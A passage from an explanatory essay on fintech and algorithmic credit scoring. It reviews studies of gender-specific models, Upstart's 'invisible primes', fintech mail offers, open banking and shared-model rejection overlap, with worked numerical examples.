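|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Men approved | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| AUC for everyone | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| AUC for women | 0.744 | 0.740 |
| Default rate among the approved | 9.8% | 10.2% |

The separate models approved 12.3% of the women the single model refused, and refused 4.0% of the women it approved. Chioda and colleagues conclude that the separate models found low-risk women the single model had missed, at almost no cost.

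The table only weakly supports the "low-risk" part. Per 1,000 people, the separate models approve about 12 more and produce about 3 more defaults. The default rate among the net additions is therefore roughly 25%, above the lender's cutoff of 20%. This estimate is rough because the published rates are rounded. The separate models also ranked women slightly less accurately, so they may simply have been more lenient toward women. The study's current abstract no longer mentions the gender result.

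Lenders' use of alternative data has not closed the gap elsewhere either. In a report focused on emerging markets, FinDev Gateway (2026) finds that women, informal workers and owners of very small businesses remain underrepresented among borrowers.

### Low scores and low risk

Most adults in the United States have a credit score, and low scores are a bigger problem than missing ones. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) studies Upstart, the fintech whose personal loan model Relman Colfax monitored. Upstart supplied the data and employed one of the three researchers, though its agreement with them was meant to protect their independence. "Invisible primes" are people who have low scores and short credit histories but are unlikely to default.

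*Invisible Primes* compares Upstart's decisions with those of a traditional model that Upstart had developed with the CFPB for reporting to regulators. The traditional model uses no information about education or jobs. In the published version of the paper, Upstart approves 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject. The 2022 draft reports that borrowers with scores below 640 who got an Upstart loan would have had a 70% chance of rejection under the traditional model.

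Upstart can approve only a small share of the low-score applicants whom a traditional model rejects, even if most of its low-score borrowers come from that group. For example, if the traditional model rejects 900 of 1,000 low-score applicants, and Upstart approves 180 of those 900 and 77 of the other 100, then Upstart has approved 20% of the rejected group, and 70% of its 257 borrowers would otherwise have been refused. Most of the 1,000 applicants would still get no loan.

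About two thirds of the improvement in accuracy came from the additional data and one third from the more sophisticated model. This supports Blattner and Nelson's view that the main problem with thin credit files is missing information. People with short credit histories, advanced degrees and salaried jobs benefited most, and the effects were stronger in areas with more minority and foreign-born residents.

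The people whom only the traditional model would accept tended to be older, to have longer credit histories, and to be less likely to have a college education. As long as banks keep using traditional models, these people can still borrow from them and Upstart's entry does them little harm, but they could lose access if banks switched to models like Upstart's. A new lender can therefore widen access to credit even if its model would narrow access for some people if every lender used it.

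Di Maggio and colleagues also tested whether the loans helped borrowers. Upstart automatically refused people whose debt payments exceeded 50% of their income or who had filed for bankruptcy in the past 36 months. Applicants just above and below these cutoffs should be similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the loan. Those who could get a loan ended up in better financial health. In a separate comparison of funded and refused applicants with similar records, funded applicants with low scores were 2.8% less likely to default on their credit cards. The cutoff comparison is more convincing, but it only covers people with heavy debts or a fairly recent bankruptcy.

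### Which lenders write to people with poor credit

*Which Lenders Are More Likely to Reach Out to Underserved Consumers* (Dolson and Jagtiani, 2021) used a survey of the credit offers that US households received from 2015 to 2018. Offers show which customers lenders want, before consumers decide whether to apply.

A personal loan offer was almost 30 percentage points more likely to come from a fintech, rather than a bank, if the recipient had a subprime score instead of a prime one. A past bankruptcy raised the chance that an offer came from a fintech by 27 points, and a recent credit denial raised it by about 4. In zip codes with mostly good credit, about 60% of fintechs' offers went to people whose own scores were below prime, compared with 27% of banks' offers.

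But among people with poor scores, fintechs favored those with higher incomes and larger existing debts, who must have had access to credit at some point. The share of minority residents in a zip code made very little difference. Dolson and Jagtiani conclude that fintechs skim the best customers only within the subprime group. That is much less harmful than taking banks' safest customers, since many people in this group had few other offers.

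Banks mostly mail credit card offers, so comparing only personal loans understates how much they offer people with poor credit. When Dolson and Jagtiani added banks' card offers, the fintechs' lead among subprime consumers fell from 24 points to 11. Older nonbank lenders, such as finance companies, mailed offers to subprime consumers even more than fintechs did, but at far higher interest rates.

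The fintechs' interest in these customers may also have been temporary. Dolson and Jagtiani cite data from the credit bureau TransUnion showing that about 60% of fintechs' new personal loans went to people with below-prime scores up to 2018, but only about 25% in 2019. Yao and Di Maggio (2020), in *Fintech Borrowers*, found that fintechs win market share by lending first to riskier borrowers and then to safer ones. A study of a fintech's early years could therefore find wider access to credit that later shrinks.

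The most direct evidence on credit cards concerns cooperation between banks and fintechs. In *The Role of Bank-Fintech Partnerships in Creating a More Inclusive Banking System*, Chernoff and Jagtiani (2023) identified about 30 partnerships, formed between 2016 and 2020, that could have given a bank new data or new ways to assess borrowers. They examined a sample of nearly a million newly opened cards, as well as 33,172 card offers from ten banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citibank and Bank of America. In the quarter after a partnership began, banks were more likely to offer cards to people with no credit score or a below-prime score, and they gave these customers larger limits than in the two quarters before.

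A bank might seek a fintech partner because it already plans to lend to riskier customers, in which case the partnership and the riskier lending would coincide even if the fintech's technology had no effect. One quarter is also a short time to connect new data, test a model and change limits. The analysis adjusts for the bank and the year, but has no comparison group of banks without partnerships. It is useful evidence that banks were expanding lending to riskier customers, but much weaker evidence about the reasons for that expansion.

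### What a better-informed rival leaves behind

When lenders compete for the same people, one lender's data affects who borrows from the other. In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants, 80 will repay and 20 will not. Lender W can't tell them apart and offers everyone a loan. Lender S refuses some of the 20. Both charge the same rate, and applicants with two offers split evenly between the lenders.

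| Bad risks that S refuses | W's good borrowers | W's bad borrowers | Rate at which W breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 10 | 40 | 15 | 37.5% |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The break-even rates assume that W recovers nothing from a bad borrower. W's model has not changed, but its customers become riskier as S's model improves, because everyone S refuses goes to W. Economists call this the winner's curse, since winning a customer may mean that a rival has seen signs of risk. W can raise its rate or stop lending. Either way, S faces less competition and can charge its safe borrowers more.

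Di Maggio and colleagues found that applicants who were refused by Upstart but got a loan elsewhere later did worse than those Upstart funded. This was true even of people with high credit scores.

*Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2022) applies the same logic to rules that let customers share their bank records with other lenders. Before such rules, a bank knows more about its customers than a fintech does because it can see their wages and spending. Sharing helps the fintech catch up, which strengthens competition and benefits at least the good borrowers. But if the fintech also has better algorithms and data of its own, sharing may give it a larger lead than the bank had. Competition then weakens, and in some cases every borrower is worse off.

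Letting customers choose whether to share their records doesn't fully protect them from higher prices. Good borrowers have the most reason to share, so lenders see anyone who refuses as riskier and charge them more. Borrowers who share also pay more, because the fintech has little competition for them. People who keep their records private on principle never gain in the model, and often lose.

The worst case depends heavily on a single fintech being dominant. If several have similar abilities, they compete with each other, and at least some borrowers benefit. Lenders in the model also compete on interest rates, whereas weaker competition in the card market might partly result in smaller limits.

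*Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2024) counts 49 countries with open banking policies. In UK data, open banking appears to help consumers get financial advice and credit, and to help small firms start borrowing from fintechs. An earlier draft found that venture capital investment in fintechs rose by 50% after countries adopted these policies. This suggests that more fintechs are entering the market, but even well-funded ones may still lend to people who already have several cards.

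In Babina and colleagues' model, data sharing for financial advice benefits everyone. Sharing for credit also brings in new lenders, but people who are costly to serve or value their privacy pay higher prices, which offsets part of the gain. The same people are likely to lose in He and colleagues' model, but the two models differ on how much competition suffers.

Indian data suggest that payment records help lenders tell good borrowers from bad ones. Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng (2026), in *Fintech Lending and Cashless Payments*, studied small firms that applied to a large fintech lender. Firms that relied more on digital payments were more likely to get a loan, paid lower rates and defaulted less, even after adjustment for credit scores. They argue that firms that divert cash have reason to avoid digital payments, which leave a record. But an honest shopkeeper whose customers prefer cash may look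 the same to the lender.

### Refused by every lender

Competition helps a refused applicant only if the next lender might decide differently. Suppose three lenders each reject 20% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, all three reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of applicants. If they use the same model with the same cutoff, all three reject 20%. Each lender's own rejection rate is 20% in both cases, so an audit of any one lender would miss the difference.

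Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure the overlap in rejections by dividing the actual share of people rejected everywhere by the share expected if decisions were independent. Here the result is 20% ÷ 0.8%, or 25. A result of 1 means that the lenders' rejections overlap no more than they would by chance.

Real lenders fall between these extremes, but sharing even part of a model can cause many of the same applicants to be rejected everywhere. If each of three lenders rejects 20 of every 100 applicants, 15 because of a credit score that all three use and 5 because of its own data, slightly more than 15% of applicants are rejected by all three. Similar cutoffs have a similar effect. In a presentation of *Invisible Primes*, Di Maggio and colleagues note that Marcus and SunTrust required a score of at least 660 for a personal loan and SoFi required 680,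 so someone with a score of 650 did not qualify at any of them.

For two groups of equal size, the effect looks like this.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by each lender | 10% | 30% |
| Rejected by all three, independent decisions | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Rejected by all three, same model | 10% | 30% |

When lenders decide independently, nearly everyone in both groups gets credit somewhere, and the gap in access is under 3 percentage points, compared with 20 when lenders share a model. Members of group B are still 27 times as likely as members of group A to be refused by every lender when decisions are independent, so a report that gave only this ratio would make the better market look worse.

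Bommasani and colleagues tested the idea on three datasets that researchers commonly use to study fairness. Models trained on the same data reliably made more of their mistakes on the same people, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. The researchers also expected models adapted from one large general-purpose model to share more mistakes, but the results were mixed and depended on the method of adaptation. Most of these experiments count wrong predictions of any kind, so they don't measure how many creditworthy people real lenders refuse.

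Every lender should refuse applicants who can't be expected to repay. But agreement among lenders is harmful when they share a mistake, such as overestimating the risk of women who pay a mortgage in a husband's name. Agreement can also hurt the lenders. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that firms competing for the same people can make worse choices overall if they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each used before.

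Human prejudice is easier to escape because it varies from place to place. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. Similarly, a minority of the Chilean loan officers produced most of the discrimination. A woman refused by one of them could reasonably try another bank, but she would have less reason to if every bank bought its decisions from the same vendor.

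A fintech with its own data can help people just by making different mistakes from other lenders. RappiCard's model, which uses no ordinary credit score, does this more than a model that adds a few variables to one. In 2019, FICO, Experian and the data company Finicity piloted an intermediate approach called UltraFICO, which let people add bank account records to their credit score. If many lenders adopted such a score, some people with thin credit files would gain, but the lenders would again share its errors.

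### Access at what price

A first credit card can be valuable but still a bad deal. The RappiCards in the 2025 slides had an average limit of 4,573 pesos (roughly $240) and annual interest rates of 55% to 87%. A cardholder who owed the average balance of 2,941 pesos for a year at 87% would pay about 2,560 pesos in interest.

RappiCard did not adjust its interest rates for risk among people without a credit history, so a reliable newcomer paid the same rate as a risky one who joined at the same time.

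| | Pesos per month |
|---|---|
| Interest | +63 |
| Merchant fees | +37 |
| Late fees | +12 |
| Other fees | +2 |
| Debt written off | −53 |
| Rewards to customers | −36 |
| Funding | −28 |
| Other costs | −11 |

The total is a loss of about 14 pesos a month. High rates did not bring high profits here, because 22% of customers fell at least 60 days behind on payments within a year. Rewards also used up nearly all the merchant fees, so the lender probably lost money on most customers who paid their balance in full each month, and depended on interest and late fees.

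A better model could reduce a lender's losses, allowing it to charge lower rates. In the slides, the lender would have earned the most by approving people whose predicted risk of default was at most 22%. Whether the lender would pass on any of the savings depends on how many rivals could identify the same good borrowers.

Chioda and colleagues also asked whether the lender should predict profit instead of default. In the 2025 slides, selecting customers by predicted profit earned less than selecting them by predicted default, because profit was much harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.598. In the version due to appear in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues (2026) find that the two approaches earn about the same. This is mildly good news for borrowers because, at least for first cards, an issuer seems to gain little by seeking people who will stay in debt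 and keep paying interest.

Upstart's borrowers with low credit scores gained access to credit and paid lower rates than the traditional model would have charged them. But among borrowers with the same credit score, the platform earned higher returns on those with advanced degrees and salaried jobs. These borrowers were paying too much for their risk, by the test that Coots and colleagues applied to another fintech. Upstart had recognized that they were safer than their scores suggested but did not fully reflect this in what it charged them.

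In the mailed offers that Dolson and Jagtiani studied, fintechs' lowest advertised rates on personal loans were generally 0.75 to 4 percentage points below those of traditional lenders, while their highest rates were well above the banks'. Fintechs therefore offered some people cheaper loans than a bank would have, and others expensive loans that a bank might not have offered at all.

Yao and Di Maggio found that fintech borrowers' cost of credit often fell only briefly, because they took on more debt, and that they defaulted more than neighbors with the same characteristics who had borrowed from traditional lenders. Di Maggio and colleagues found that Upstart's loans improved people's finances, but they compared people who got a loan with people who were refused one. Both findings can be true, because a fintech loan can be better than no loan for someone whom banks reject and still be a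 poor choice for someone who uses it to add to debts at a bank.
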